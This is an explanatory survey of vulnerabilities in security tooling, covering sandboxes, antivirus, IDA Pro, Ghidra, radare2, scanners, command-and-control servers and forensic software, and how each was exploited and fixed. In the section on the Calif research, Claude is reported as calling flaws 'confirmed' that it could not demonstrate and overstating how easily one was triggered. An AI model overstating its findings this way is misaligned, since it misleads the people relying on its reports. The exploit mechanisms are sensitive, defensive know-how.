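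Attackers used the same ExifTool flaw elsewhere, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in November 2021, according to NVD's *CVE-2021-22204*. ExifTool is written in Perl, which is memory-safe, like the language JODE is written in. In 2026 the UAE Cyber Security Council warned of another ExifTool flaw that let commands hidden in an image's metadata run on macOS.

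### Isolating the antivirus engine

Antivirus software on an ordinary computer does much of the same preparation. Ormandy (2015) called antivirus "a vast and highly privileged attack surface" after finding flaws in Kaspersky's file scanning, its inspection of encrypted web traffic and its connections to the browser.

Symantec's products had an even riskier design. Malware authors often compress their programs with software called a packer, which changes how the file looks to a scanner. An antivirus engine must undo this, either with an unpacker written for that packer or by emulating the program until it unpacks itself. Ormandy (2016) found that Symantec's unpackers on Windows ran in the kernel. One of them used one size given in the file to reserve memory and another to copy data into it. This was the same mistake as the 400 bytes in a 32-byte buffer, but in the kernel it could give an attacker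 control of the whole computer. Symantec scanned files as they arrived, so receiving an email was enough to trigger the flaw.

The same engine ran in all Symantec and Norton antivirus products, some of which could not update automatically. It included open-source libraries that Symantec had not updated for at least seven years, and dozens of publicly known vulnerabilities in them affected its products. FireEye's copy of p7zip and the scanners' copies of ExifTool had the same problem on a smaller scale. In each case, a flaw was already public, but the company using the program had not yet installed a fix or worked around it. Ormandy recommended putting unpackers and emulators in a sandbox, and complained that vendors often cut corners.

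Microsoft eventually added a sandbox to Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. On 6 May 2017, Ormandy and Silvanovich found a flaw in Defender's engine that allowed code execution when it scanned a hostile file. Microsoft issued an emergency fix two days later, according to CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017), and said the engine would normally update itself within 48 hours. In October 2018, prompted by researchers' findings in Defender's parsers, Microsoft released a version that could run them in a sandbox. Sheridan's *Windows Defender* (2018) quoted Mady Marinescu of the Defender team, who called the project a "complex undertaking".

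Microsoft says it split Defender into two processes. One runs with few privileges and handles scanning untrusted files and unpacking containers, while the other keeps the privileges needed to inspect the whole computer. Both can read the malware definitions from shared memory, but neither can change them there while running. The restricted process requests pieces of a file as it needs them, which avoids copying every file in full. The privileged process still repairs infected files, so that an attacker who takes over a parser cannot use the repair function to tamper with programs.

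Defender's sandbox provides the isolation that FireEye's static analysis lacked, but many Defender users may not have it. The Hacker News (2018) noted that the sandbox was off by default, and Microsoft still instructs administrators to turn it on manually. Without it, Defender scans files in its privileged process.

In 2018 Microsoft said it had not seen real attacks targeting Defender, according to *Windows Defender Can Now Run in a Sandbox* (Simek, 2018). But on 2 April 2026 a disgruntled researcher published a Defender flaw called BlueHammer with exploit code, and SecurityWeek reported that attackers used it before Microsoft patched it on 14 April. In May, Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)* reported two more exploited flaws. One could stop Defender from working, and the other gave an attacker SYSTEM privileges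 because Defender mishandled links when accessing files. The p7zip bug in FireEye's appliance was the same general kind of mistake as this second flaw.

OffSeq's *Microsoft Patches Exploited UnDefend and RedSun Defender Zero-Days* links these two flaws to the RedSun and UnDefend exploits. RedSun abused a logic error in Defender's file repair, according to *Dangerous “RedSun” zero-day vulnerability discovered in Microsoft Defender*. Microsoft had deliberately left that work outside the sandbox. The exploit required an account on the computer, which makes it less dangerous than a flaw that an email can trigger. But it shows that isolating the parsers is not enough, because the privileged process still acts on files that an attacker can move or replace.

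Attackers can also reach a malware appliance through its web interface and other management services, without sending a sample. In April 2026, Fortinet patched two critical flaws in its FortiSandbox appliance. The first let outsiders run commands and the second let them bypass the login. CyberScoop reported that attackers were exploiting the first by 9 June and the second by 11 June. Keeping the management interface on a restricted network would have helped, but isolating the analysis of samples would not. SC Media quoted a warning against assuming that the intruders had made the appliance pass malware as clean. The flaws gave them control of the machine, but changing its verdicts would have taken further work.

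## Disassemblers and decompilers: IDA Pro, Ghidra and radare2

Unlike a malware sandbox, a disassembler does not run the program it examines. (The Java decompiler inside FireEye's appliance was unusual in executing parts of its input.) But a disassembler has to find a program's instructions before it can translate them, using data that the malware's author wrote. Most executable files start with headers that give the position and size of each section. The disassembler parses these, then the tables of functions that the program uses from other files, and it sometimes has to decompress the sections too.

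The program often comes with other files. Debugging symbols record the names programmers gave their functions, which makes disassembled code much easier to follow. Analysts save their own names, comments and settings in a project or database that they can pass to a colleague, and some teams keep shared projects on a server. Disassemblers also run plugins, small programs that add features, from a folder on the analyst's computer, so anyone who can write a file to that folder can run code.

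### IDA Pro in 2014

By 2014 IDA Pro could open more than 30 file formats, including programs for PalmPilot organisers and old Nintendo consoles, and disassemble code for more than 60 processor families. As with Wireshark's dissectors, an attacker could pick a format that hardly anyone had tested.

Jurczyk spent about three weeks of evenings that summer looking for flaws in IDA and found 12, all memory corruption, in the parsers for six formats. One was in code that Hex-Rays had taken from an open-source project to unpack programs for Symbian phones. Jurczyk thought the code was exceptionally well written for its kind, but one comparison was off by one, so a file could make IDA write four bytes past the end of a 1,316-byte buffer.

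Another of the flaws affected more than half of the formats that IDA could read. IDA's memory routines checked whether a size had grown past the largest number a 32-bit program can hold. If it had, they requested about 3.7 billion bytes from the operating system instead of reporting an error, because the programmers assumed that such a request would always fail. But a 32-bit program on 64-bit Linux can have nearly four billion bytes free in one stretch, so the request succeeded and IDA continued as if it had the even larger block it needed.

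Hex-Rays had switched on the standard protections against memory attacks and replaced some risky C functions with safer versions. It also ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders $3,000 for each critical flaw they reported, and its bounty page listed many fixes since 2011. The reward was one reason Jurczyk looked for flaws. The company declined to fix two of the 12 flaws because it considered the attack unrealistic.

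Jurczyk still concluded that flaws in IDA were easy to find. He expected less famous disassemblers to be just as vulnerable, since fewer people test them. That same autumn, Zalewski warned of a similar problem in the strings program, a utility that many analysts did not think of as a parser.

### Ghidra's first year

The US National Security Agency (NSA) released Ghidra, its free disassembler and decompiler, in March 2019. According to thewhiteh4t's *Ghidra v9.0 Remote Code Execution*, Matthew Hickey was the first to report a security problem in it. When started in debug mode, Ghidra opened a debugging port to the whole network, and anyone who connected could control the program. Most analysts have no reason to use debug mode, so the flaw probably exposed few of them. The NSA closed the port to outsiders in version 9.0.1 that same month, according to its *Ghidra 12.1 Change History (May 2026)*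 (2026).

Version 9.0.1 also fixed a flaw in how Ghidra read saved projects. Ghidra stored project settings in XML, a text format that lets a file refer to material elsewhere, and its parser followed those references. SecurityWeek reported that a researcher known as sghctoma found the flaw right after Ghidra's release, and that an attacker only had to persuade someone to open or restore a crafted project.

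In September, another flaw in Ghidra's handling of XML files became public before a fix was ready. The NSA replied on Twitter that the conditions for an attack were rare and that the flaw was not serious "as long as you don't accept XML files from an untrusted source", according to Packt Hub's *An unpatched vulnerability in NSA's Ghidra allows a remote attacker to compromise*. The flaw did require an experimental mode, but as general advice this is hard for malware analysts to follow, because their job is to examine files from untrusted sources. The next major release removed the insecure XML components from Ghidra.

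That release also stopped a malicious project archive from writing files outside its folder. The security tracker for Nixpkgs, a Linux software collection, lists the same class of flaw in two other parts of Ghidra. The extension installer had it until version 12.0.2, and the colour theme importer had it until 12.0.4, in March 2026. The network mistake also recurred in Ghidra's debugger, a different component from the one Hickey had reported. Until May 2026, the debugger listened by default on every network connection, not only for programs on the same computer.

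Ghidra is mostly written in Java, so few of these flaws involved memory corruption. The tracker does list some in the decompiler, which is written in C++.

### Text that turned into a command

Analysts using Ghidra can add comments to a program, including links that run a command when clicked. Ghidra also generated comments automatically from text in Mac programs, and it processed links in those comments the same way. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-4946* (2026), a security group's advisory, explains that a malware author could make Ghidra display an innocent-looking label such as "View License". If the analyst clicked it, Ghidra ran the attacker's command without a warning. The same text can also reach a language model helping with the analysis.

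AHA! noted that an attacker could design a program to trigger a security alert so that an analyst would open it. The attack still needed a click. The advisory mentions a demonstration but no real attacks. The NSA fixed the flaw in version 12.0.3 on 19 February 2026. A related flaw in how Ghidra on Windows opened web links in comments remained until version 12.1 in May.

### The field next to the repaired one

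In April the security firm Calif began publishing flaws its researchers had found in disassemblers with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Calif says that AI writes its technical reports and that the firm leaves the errors in, although people check that each demonstration works. The vendors' notices are therefore better evidence for the details, and they confirm the flaws in IDA Pro and Ghidra.

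The first target was radare2, a free disassembler that people operate by typing commands. *Discovering a 0-Day in Zero Day* (Lam, 2026) describes the flaw. When an analyst loads debugging symbols, radare2 generates and runs a list of its own commands, which attach a name to each address. One command used a cleaned version of each name, with special characters removed. Another included the original name from the debugging file, unchanged, so that radare2 could display it. A crafted name could end that command early and begin a new one, including one that starts another program on the computer. This is command injection, in which data becomes part of a command.

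Claude took about an hour to find this flaw, with much direction. It first suggested five flaws that needed unusual settings or the user's approval. It then listed seven "confirmed" ones, including serious memory errors that it could not demonstrate. Claude had also noticed recent fixes for command injection in radare2's history, and Lam told it to look for places where the developers had failed to sanitize a name. When Claude found one, it reported that opening a program was enough to trigger the flaw. But its demonstration also required the analyst to load the symbols. OSV's *CVE-2026-40517* (2026), the entry in a public vulnerability database, describes the same condition.

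Claude's first repair cleaned the name in the second command too. That blocked the attack but also garbled legitimate names, because many C++ function names contain punctuation. After Lam objected, Claude proposed encoding the name as plain letters, digits and a few harmless symbols, and decoding it on arrival. The maintainers accepted this fix about two hours after the report.

The repair covered only one of two vulnerable fields. A few lines earlier, the same routine copied the name of a program section from the debugging file into a comment at the end of a command, and that name could also break out of the comment and become a command. The name had room for only a few characters, but Calif found a way around the limit. Lam and Nguyen (2026) wrote in *All Your Reverse Engineering Tools Are Belong to US* that the AI found this second flaw by reading the first repair and checking what else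 went into the same output. They reported it two days after the first, and the maintainers fixed it immediately. OSV's *CVE-2026-40499* (2026) and the entry for the symbol-name flaw both list version 6.1.4 as the first safe release.

The first repair correctly encoded the field in Lam's report but left the underlying problem, which was that radare2 built commands out of text from a hostile file. If radare2 had attached the names through an internal function instead of generating commands, neither field could have become a command. A maintainer with an afternoon to fix a critical bug will naturally choose the smaller change. But a published repair also shows attackers where to look for similar mistakes, and they can now check the surrounding code quickly.

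### The filter that only the server had

Several analysts can work on one project through a Ghidra Server. The server and the client, which is the Ghidra program on each analyst's computer, exchange serialized Java objects, which the receiver rebuilds. Rebuilding them carries the same danger as loading data in Python's pickle format. The NSA's developers knew this and gave the server a filter that accepted only approved types of object, but they gave the client no filter.

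They may have assumed that the server would belong to the analyst's own organisation, but whoever made the project chose the server. A Ghidra project file can contain a server's address, and Ghidra connected to that address as soon as the analyst opened the project, without showing the address or asking permission. A hostile server could send its objects in reply to the client's first request, before any login. Lam and Nguyen found the flaw in every version from 9.1 onwards.

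Turning this into code execution took more work, because the attacker could only use types of object that the client already had. One source of such objects was Jython, a library that runs Python scripts inside Java programs. Its developers had already blocked one known route to code execution, but this repair was also incomplete, and Calif's AI found another type of object in the library that made code execution possible. Lam and Nguyen thought the whole attack would normally have taken a researcher about a week.

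Version 12.1 added filters to the client and tightened those on the server, according to the NSA's *Ghidra* release notes. It also made Jython an optional extension, though the notes do not link this change to the attack. The NSA asked users to report any legitimate objects that the new filters rejected. Such a filter can break normal work if its list of allowed objects is too short, which may be one reason developers hesitate to add filters where they do not expect an attack.

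The WinDbg flaw that Ionescu found was similar. In both cases, the developers had considered attacks in one direction, but data also came back in the other.

The server also had an older flaw, present since Ghidra's first public release in 2019. In one login mode, users must sign a random message with a private key to prove that they own the certificate they present. *Claude Found an Auth Bypass in NSA's Ghidra Server* (Lam, 2026) showed that if the signature was missing, the server skipped the check and accepted the login. An attacker needed a valid certificate from the same organisation, so the main risk came from insiders or someone who had stolen a colleague's certificate. The attacker could then log in as an administrator and change the function names and comments that other analysts relied on, and the server's log would show only the administrator's name.

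### Settings saved in an IDA database

IDA Pro was a harder target because its source code is not public. In *Using IDA to Find Bugs in IDA (with Claude)*, Lam (2026) describes connecting Claude to a copy of IDA so that Claude could read IDA's own decompiled code. IDA uses part of the Clang compiler to interpret the data types that an analyst defines, and it saves the options for Clang in the database. Anyone who sent an analyst a database could therefore choose those options.

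Claude first examined an older version of this feature that hardly anyone used. It then tried to make Clang load the attacker's code directly, failed, and concluded that code execution was impossible. Lam disagreed and asked it to study the other options. Claude found that one group of them could make Clang write text chosen by the attacker to a file in IDA's plugin folder. IDA would run that file the next time it started. The feature was off by default, but the database could switch it on.

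Tenable's *CVE-2026-45181* (2026) rates the flaw as medium and lists versions 9.2 and 9.3 as affected. Hex-Rays fixed it in service pack 9.3sp2, which accepts only a short list of approved Clang options. A list of forbidden options would have been weaker, because someone would have had to recognise every dangerous option among Clang's hundreds.

According to Hex-Rays' *IDA 9.3sp2*, the company also audited the code around the reported flaws and fixed ten more problems. The same release fixed memory errors that other researchers had reported in the WebAssembly parser and in three command-line tools. Malformed files could still corrupt IDA's memory twelve years after Jurczyk's audit, so the newer kinds of flaw had not replaced the old ones.

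Calif later had Claude repeat the work on the IDA flaw using several connections to a disassembler, and scored how much of the known result each run recovered. With the most economical connection, the stronger of two Claude models recovered 95% of the result and took 16 minutes on average. Calif already knew about the flaw, so these runs do not show how often Claude would find an unknown one, but they suggest that the original discovery was not just luck.

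### When Calif published

Calif published some of these flaws before a fixed release was available and held others back.

| Tool and flaw | Details public (2026) | Fixed release |
|---|---|---|
| radare2, symbol names | 6 April | 6.1.4 |
| radare2, section names | 8 April | 6.1.4 |
| Ghidra Server, login | 8 April | 12.1, in May |
| Ghidra client, unfiltered objects | 21 April | 12.1, in May |
| IDA Pro, compiler options | 8 May | 9.3sp2, by 8 May |
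| Binary Ninja Sidekick | Not published by late November | No fix announced |

The radare2 project asks people to report security flaws in its public bug tracker, as Calif did. Anyone could read the first report during the two hours before the maintainers fixed the flaw. People who installed releases instead of building from the latest source code remained exposed until version 6.1.4.

Calif posted its account of the Ghidra Server flaw 23 minutes before reporting it to the NSA's developers, who accepted a fix the next day. Nearly two weeks later, Calif published the client flaw with working attack code and a proposed fix. Ghidra 12.1 did not come out until May, so users of the latest release went at least ten days with the client flaw public and no finished update available. Lam and Nguyen acknowledged that they had released a zero-day and joked that a competent NSA would already have known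 about it. But the release put the many analysts who use Ghidra outside the NSA at risk.

Calif waited for Hex-Rays to release its service pack before describing the IDA flaw. Hex-Rays paid a bounty for the report, which may have been a reason to wait. However, Calif has not explained why it treated the two vendors differently.

Sidekick is an AI assistant for Binary Ninja, a commercial disassembler made by Vector 35. In April, Lam and Nguyen said only that a flaw in Sidekick allowed code execution when an analyst opened something an attacker had sent. In late November, Calif's *reversing*, an index of its articles on the subject, listed none about Sidekick. cve.yack.one's *Vector35* lists only two vulnerabilities in Binary Ninja itself, including one from 2021 that let a malicious file run code.

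The NSA fixed another security flaw in Ghidra after version 12.1, in version 12.2. OSV's *CVE-2026-52756* (2026) describes a server in Ghidra's debugger that accepted file locations from outsiders who hadn't logged in and used them without checking them.

### Deceiving the analyst

The two North Korean campaigns that became public in 2021, the pirated copies of IDA Pro and the invented researchers with their Visual Studio project, relied on deception and not on flaws in either program. When a victim started the pirated IDA, one of its added libraries scheduled a task that downloaded another, which in turn fetched the attackers' software. (Stroud dates Google's report on the invented researchers to 2022, but Google published it in January 2021.)

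Stroud showed that someone could booby-trap a copy of Ghidra in much the same way, by adding code to a folder meant for patches, and stressed that this was not a vulnerability. People outside governments also use this kind of deception. Stroud cites researchers at Leiden University who found that 10% of the GitHub repositories offering demonstration exploits contained code meant to steal data.

The campaign with invented researchers is the stronger evidence that attackers want access to analysts in particular. Anyone might download a pirated program, but here the attackers chose individuals and built relationships with them. They presumably thought those people's computers held something worth weeks of conversation. The campaign is less informative about whether attackers would use flaws in analysts' tools, because an attacker may not need a flaw if a researcher will open a project for a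 new acquaintance.

The same approach would have been well suited to exploiting the Ghidra client flaw. Before version 12.1, opening a malicious Ghidra project could have given its sender control of the researcher's computer. A researcher willing to open a stranger's Visual Studio project would probably have opened a Ghidra project too, and might have considered it safer because it holds notes about a program rather than source code to build.

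Stroud recommends that researchers sign the code they publish so that others can check who wrote it. This would help if someone altered a well-known researcher's work or posted malware under that person's name. It would have done little against the campaigns of 2021, because people who install pirated software already expect it to be modified, and attackers who invent a researcher can sign malicious code under that name.

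## Exploit frameworks and scanners: attacks from the target

Whoever controls the target of a penetration test writes the replies that the tester's software, or an AI agent doing the tester's job, has to read. This danger is less obvious than the one an analyst faces when opening a suspicious program in a disassembler. The analyst knows that an attacker probably wrote the program, while penetration testers naturally think of the target as the side at risk.

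A scanner is the simplest tool of this kind. It sends requests to a target, collects the replies and compiles a report. A web server's reply starts with short labelled fields called headers, one of which usually names the server's software. Testers want that name because old versions have known flaws. The scanner therefore copies the field into its report, even though the server's owner can put any text in it.

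### A test of 78 scanners

*Never Trust Your Victim* (Valenza, Costa and Armando, 2020) examines what happens when that text contains a script. Many scanners present their reports as web pages. If the scanner copies the text without neutralising the characters that browsers treat as code, the tester's browser runs the script. This is cross-site scripting, a well-known web flaw. Attackers usually use it against a website's visitors, but here the website's owner uses it against the person scanning the site.

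The attacker in their model controls the scanned server completely and can try out popular scanners in advance, but can't see how a scanner works inside or make anyone start a scan.

Their test system, RevOK, acted as both the tester and the target. As the target, it first sent replies with unique random strings in up to 14 places, then searched the finished report for those strings. Because some scanners stop processing a reply that looks odd, RevOK built its replies using statistics on the headers that real websites send. In the second phase, wherever a string had reached the report, RevOK sent a harmless script in its place and checked whether the script opened a small window. The researchers ran ten rounds on each scanner and then reviewed the results by hand.

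Of the 78 scanners, 67 copied at least one string into the report, and 36 let a script run. The body of the web page reached the report in 14 scanners, only one of which was vulnerable through it. The server software's name reached the report in 51, of which 26 were vulnerable through it. Valenza and colleagues explain that the body normally contains web code, so a scanner that copied it unchanged would break its own report's layout. Developers had dealt with this problem because it occurs on ordinary websites, but they often missed the fields that cause trouble only when an attacker fills them in.

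Most of the 78 tools were free websites, many of them for search-engine optimisation or for checking where a link leads, so the figure of 36 does not mean that nearly half of professional security scanners were vulnerable. Only ten tools ran on the tester's own computer. Three of those were vulnerable, while the widely used Nmap, Nessus, OpenVAS and OWASP ZAP passed. The researchers also left out tools that nobody had maintained for five years, paid tools without a trial version, and services that scan only on their own schedule.

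However, the test covered only one class of flaw and used only replies from web servers. A scanner that passed could still have a memory error in the code that reads those replies, or mishandle another protocol. The test could not have found an earlier flaw in Metasploit Pro, one of the vulnerable tools, that let a malicious project file write files outside the intended folder when imported.

Nmap passed the test, but Nmap Online, a website that runs Nmap for its visitors, failed. Presumably the website put text from the target into its own pages without sanitizing it. People use such a service partly to stay anonymous, because the target sees the website's address instead of theirs. A script from the target running in their browser could reveal who they are. CheckShortURL had a similar problem. People use it to find out where a shortened link leads without opening it, but a hostile link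 could make the report redirect them there.

The researchers notified the makers of all 36 tools. Twelve replied, all within two days, and five fixed the flaw within ten days. The other 24 did not answer the first message.

### Metasploit

The most serious flaw was in Metasploit Pro, a commercial security testing program from Rapid7. Testers read scan results in the same web interface they use to control the program, so a script hidden in a scanned server's reply could use those controls. It could turn on a diagnostic console, which was off by default, and use it to run commands on the tester's computer. Because Metasploit Pro ran as root, the server's owner could take full control of that computer.

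Cross-site scripting often only hijacks someone's session on a website. It was much worse here because the page that displayed hostile text could also run commands. Rapid7 released a patch on 14 May 2020 and, according to Valenza and colleagues, began checking its other products for the same kind of attack.

That October, Rapid7 dealt with two flaws in the Metasploit Framework, the free collection of attacks underlying the commercial product. The first was in a tool that can hide a tester's code inside an existing Android app. Rapid7 (2020) explained that the tool copied details such as the owner's name from the app into a command without cleaning them. A malicious app could therefore run commands on the tester's computer. This is the same class of flaw as the one in radare2's handling of symbol names. It was harder to exploit than a flaw that a scan triggers, because the attacker first had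 to get a tester to choose the malicious app as a template.

MITRE's *Client-Side Command Injection in Rapid7 Metasploit* credits Justin Steven with finding, reporting and fixing the flaw. Steven also wrote a Metasploit module that exploits it, which Rapid7 added to the collection under the heading "Hack Metasploit with Metasploit".

The second flaw was in a module that attacked services using Distributed Ruby, a library that lets Ruby programs on different computers call each other's functions. These services rebuild objects they receive over the network, and the module sent them one crafted to run the tester's code. This weakness became public in March 2011, according to Rapid7's *Distributed Ruby Remote Code Execution* (2018). The module used the same library to talk to its target, so a hostile target could send a crafted object back. Whoever wrote the module knew such objects were dangerous,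 because the attack consisted of sending one. Ghidra's developers made a similar mistake with the objects their client received.

According to MITRE's *Metasploit Framework 'drb_remote_codeexec' code execution* (2020), Jeff Dileo of the security firm NCC Group found the flaw. An attacker would have to set up a decoy service and entice a tester to run this particular module against it. The opportunity is narrow, although defenders do run decoy servers to attract attackers. A successful attack could compromise the tester's whole computer because Metasploit usually runs with elevated rights.

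Rapid7's release notes of 26 October listed a fix, but the company later removed the module, possibly because it had decided that the library could not be made safe. A talk at the security conference NorthSec the following year called Distributed Ruby "fundamentally unsafe" and also discussed how existing attacks on it were themselves insecure.

### Servers that control compromised machines

After breaking in, testers may use command-and-control software to manage many compromised machines at once. A small program on each machine, called an implant, fetches instructions from a central team server and sends back results, including files and passwords. The testers direct the server from client programs on their own computers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) mentions legitimate uses such as research, education and mock attacks that test an organisation's defences. Criminals use the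 same software to control machines they have broken into.

The implant runs on someone else's machine. An owner who notices it can study it, imitate it and send the server whatever they like. The server may by then have access to much of a client's network, which is why IBM X-Force Red, a team of testers at IBM, considers flaws in this software a priority for both criminals and counterintelligence services.

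On 28 September 2016 the maker of Cobalt Strike, the best-known commercial product, issued an emergency advisory warning customers of a flaw that allowed code execution on the team server. The company reported signs that someone was already exploiting the flaw and had erased the logs afterwards (Cobalt Strike, 2016). It released a narrow fix that day, a broader one the next day and a full update on 3 October.

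The server stored each downloaded file in a folder named after the compromised machine's internal address, which the implant supplied. It removed references to parent folders from the file's own path, though not very thoroughly, and it did not check the address. An attacker posing as an implant could therefore send part of a path in place of the address and write a file anywhere on the server. The attacker could easily get the information needed to pose as an implant, because the server gave a copy of the implant to anyone who requested it.

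The server also accepted results for tasks it had never assigned, so the impostor could start a file transfer that no tester had requested. In the full update, Cobalt Strike gave stored files random names, checked every final path, and refused most messages from a new implant with no tasks. Validating the address would have blocked the known attack, but the other changes also limited what an impostor could do with a field the developers had overlooked.

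In 2021, researchers at the security company SentinelOne found a way to crash Cobalt Strike's server. SentinelLabs' *Hotcobalt* explains that an implant sending a screenshot first stated the image's size, and the server reserved that much memory without checking whether the size was reasonable. A few very large sizes could use up the memory and cut the server off from its implants until someone restarted it. Cobalt Strike is written in Java, which is memory-safe, but memory safety does not stop a program from reserving too much memory.

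The following year, a researcher known as Beichendream reported that a malformed user name sent by an implant could lead to code execution. Cobalt Strike released version 4.7.1 to fix the flaw, but IBM's testers analyzed the patch and found that it checked only some of the text an implant could send. Cobalt Strike's client was built with Java Swing, a toolkit that interprets certain text as HTML. A compromised machine could still present a file with a crafted name and take over a tester's computer when the tester browsed the machine's folders.

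Version 4.7.2 followed within weeks and stopped the client from interpreting any text as web code. This repair was safer because it did not require the developers to list every field an attacker might control.

Cobalt Strike's developer did not request a CVE for the second flaw because, according to its notice, the fault lay in Java Swing and affected other programs too. IBM requested one anyway. GCVE, a vulnerability database, records that CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in March 2023. The entries do not identify the victims, so the attackers may have targeted testers, criminals or both.

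### Open-source command-and-control frameworks

Include Security's *Vulnerabilities in Open Source C2 Frameworks* (2024) describes flaws in five free alternatives to Cobalt Strike and how their developers responded.

| Framework | Who could attack | What they gained | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliver | A logged-in operator | Full control of the server | Removed the feature before a stable release |
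| Havoc | A logged-in operator | Commands on the server | Left unfixed in the main version during a rewrite |
| Covenant | A logged-in user | Administrator rights, then commands | Said it would be fixed when work resumed |
| Ninja | Anyone posing as an implant | Files written anywhere on the server | No reply |
| SHAD0W | Anyone posing as an implant, with some action by the operator | Commands on the server | No reply |

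Only the Ninja and SHAD0W flaws allowed an attack from the target's side. The others required an account, although Havoc's default settings created two accounts with the same well-known password. The reviewer turned to lesser-known frameworks to find flaws that needed no login, so the table does not show how common such flaws are. The reviewer also looked briefly at a sixth framework, Mythic, and found nothing obvious. Covenant's developer asked the firm to add that Covenant was a hobby project that had never had a professional security evaluation.

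Include Security attributes the flaws to the number of jobs a team server does. The server builds implants, displays information from compromised machines and stores files taken from them, and in each job outside text can reach a powerful function. The developers usually checked that text but missed one place. For example, Havoc cleaned every value in one command except the service name.

Ninja's flaw needed the same conditions as one researchers found in another framework, Empire, in 2016. Sliver's design avoided this flaw because its server accepts a file only when an operator has asked for it, and the implant does not choose where the file goes. Ninja's developers could have copied this approach, but knowledge of old flaws does not seem to spread well between small projects. Packet Storm, an archive of security reports, lists another case from 2024 in which someone posing as an implant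 could take over an operator's session in the NorthStar framework and then run programs on every machine the framework controlled.

A target can also exploit a scanner that has no flaw in its code. Praetorian's *Your Vulnerability Scanner Might Be Your Weakest Link* describes an authorised test in which the firm's testers took over a server at a large financial company. The company's vulnerability scanner soon logged in to the server with a highly privileged account, and the testers captured the credentials. Praetorian sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the story, but the mechanism is simple. The company could have limited the damage by giving the scanner fewer rights.

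### Whether to report flaws in dual-use tools

Many criminals use pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, so a flaw in it can help defenders. For years its team server added a stray space to its replies to web requests. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT used the space and old internet scans to identify 7,718 servers, according to Security Affairs' *A Cobalt Strike flaw exposed attackers’ infrastructure*. The number visible fell after the start of 2019, most likely because the vendor had removed the space, Fox-IT thought. The change helped legitimate testers, who also need to avoid detection, but it hid any criminals who installed the update.

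SentinelOne faced a harder choice with the Cobalt Strike crash it found in 2021. It had seen criminals use the tool against many of its customers, and it could have kept the flaw secret and used it to disrupt the criminals. It reported the flaw instead, because Cobalt Strike was "ultimately a legitimate product", and waited more than three months for the fix.

The main argument for reporting these flaws is that they expose testers too, and the 2016 attack shows that other people find them. A testing firm can't protect its clients from a flaw that only someone else knows about.

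Schneier (2021), in *Cobalt Strike Vulnerability Affects Botnet Servers*, saw an advantage in how the 2021 fix reached users. He pointed out that licensed users got the patch at once, while pirated copies would get it later. In the meantime, defenders could pose as implants and crash the criminals' servers. Someone could go further and argue for never reporting such flaws, because a secret flaw would stay useful for longer.

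That argument is weak for a flaw like this one. A crash lasts only until the criminals restart the server, and they may learn from it that someone has noticed them. The server may also be an innocent company's hacked computer, and crashing it without permission could be illegal. Secrecy would leave testers exposed just to allow a temporary disruption, whereas reporting the flaw protected paying customers first and still gave defenders some time. Silence is easier to justify for a quirk like the stray space, which let defenders find criminals' servers without giving anyone control of a tester's server.

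Publishing technical details raises the same problem. SentinelOne released working code for the crash with its account, which could help defenders but also anyone who wanted to attack a tester's unpatched server. NCC Group published a detailed study of the 2016 flaw long after the fix, when testers had had plenty of time to update. It hoped to help defenders detect Cobalt Strike and to show testers why they should harden their servers.

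Defenders lose the advantage Schneier described when a framework is free. Anyone can download a new version of Sliver as soon as its developers publish it, so a fix reaches criminals as quickly as it reaches testers.

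## Forensic software: EnCase and Cellebrite

Forensic software, like a penetration tester's scanner, has to withstand hostile input, because the owner of a seized disk or phone may have planted malicious files on it. It also has to produce a report that a court can rely on. A tester whose laptop is compromised can wipe it and repeat the scan, but if malicious files on a suspect's phone compromise an examiner's computer, the report may omit evidence against a guilty person or include false evidence against an innocent one.

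Courts have suggested, and sometimes required, that investigators work from exact copies, as the lawyer Chris Ridder explains in *Evidentiary Implications of Potential Security Weaknesses in Forensic Software*. To show that a copy has not changed, the software calculates a hash, a short value derived from all the data. Changing even one byte changes the hash, and anyone with the copy can recalculate it before trial.

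A matching hash does not show that the software read the copy correctly. If a parser skips a folder, the report will omit that folder and the hash will still match. The hash also does not protect against hostile code that changes the data before the software calculates the hash.

### EnCase and The Sleuth Kit in 2007

In the summer of 2007 iSEC Partners, a San Francisco security company, announced flaws in two forensic programs it had spent six months testing. They were EnCase, a commercial product from Guidance Software that police forces and companies used, and The Sleuth Kit, a free program that Brian Carrier maintained.

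iSEC's researchers fuzzed both programs with damaged file systems, email databases and partition tables (which list the sections of a disk). Their abstract for a conference talk, DEF CON's *Breaking Forensics Software* (2007), says that important security flaws appeared within minutes. An InfoWorld report, *Researchers* (2007), put the total at about a dozen bugs that could crash the programs or possibly install software on an investigator's machine. Liston (2007), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, listed nine new CVEs, three for EnCase and six for The Sleuth Kit, mostly in the parsing of malformed files.

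Guidance Software replied on 26 July, six days before iSEC released its paper. In *Guidance Software response to iSEC report on EnCase*, Gill (2007) responded to six problems one by one.

| Damaged data | Effect on EnCase | Guidance Software's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Partition table | Could not copy the volume | Copy the whole physical disk instead |
| NTFS, the usual Windows file system | Crashed while copying | Turn off automatic reading of the file system |
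| Microsoft Exchange email database | Crashed during a search | Do not copy and search at once with every option on |
| NTFS records | Showed an error and left out the damaged records | iSEC knew of no way to exploit this |
| Folder containing a link back to its parent | Had difficulty reading the folder | Trained examiners recognise hidden data |
| Very deeply nested folders | Crashed when the examiner expanded them all | Expand only some of them |

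Gill was right that most of these problems had workarounds. An examiner notices a crash and can try another method. As Gill described them, none of the six problems let a disk run code on the examiner's computer.

But Gill also wrote that the problems had "nothing to do with the security of the product". That claim is hard to defend, because a flaw that lets a suspect crash an investigator's software meets the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. Gill doubted that suspects would try it, since damaging a partition table or file system would probably disable their own computers. That would not deter someone who damaged a spare disk or expected the police to come. Gill also pointed out that iSEC had found only six failures in "tens of thousands" of tests, but an attacker needs only one failure and can use it repeatedly.

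The damaged records and the looped folder mattered most for evidence because they kept the examiner from seeing everything in the copy. The copy itself may well have been intact, and Gill said that none of the six problems affected the integrity of evidence collection. Gill replied to the concern about hidden data that deliberate hiding is itself incriminating, even when the data stays hidden. That helps only if the examiner notices the hiding, and the hidden document would usually be more useful to a prosecutor.

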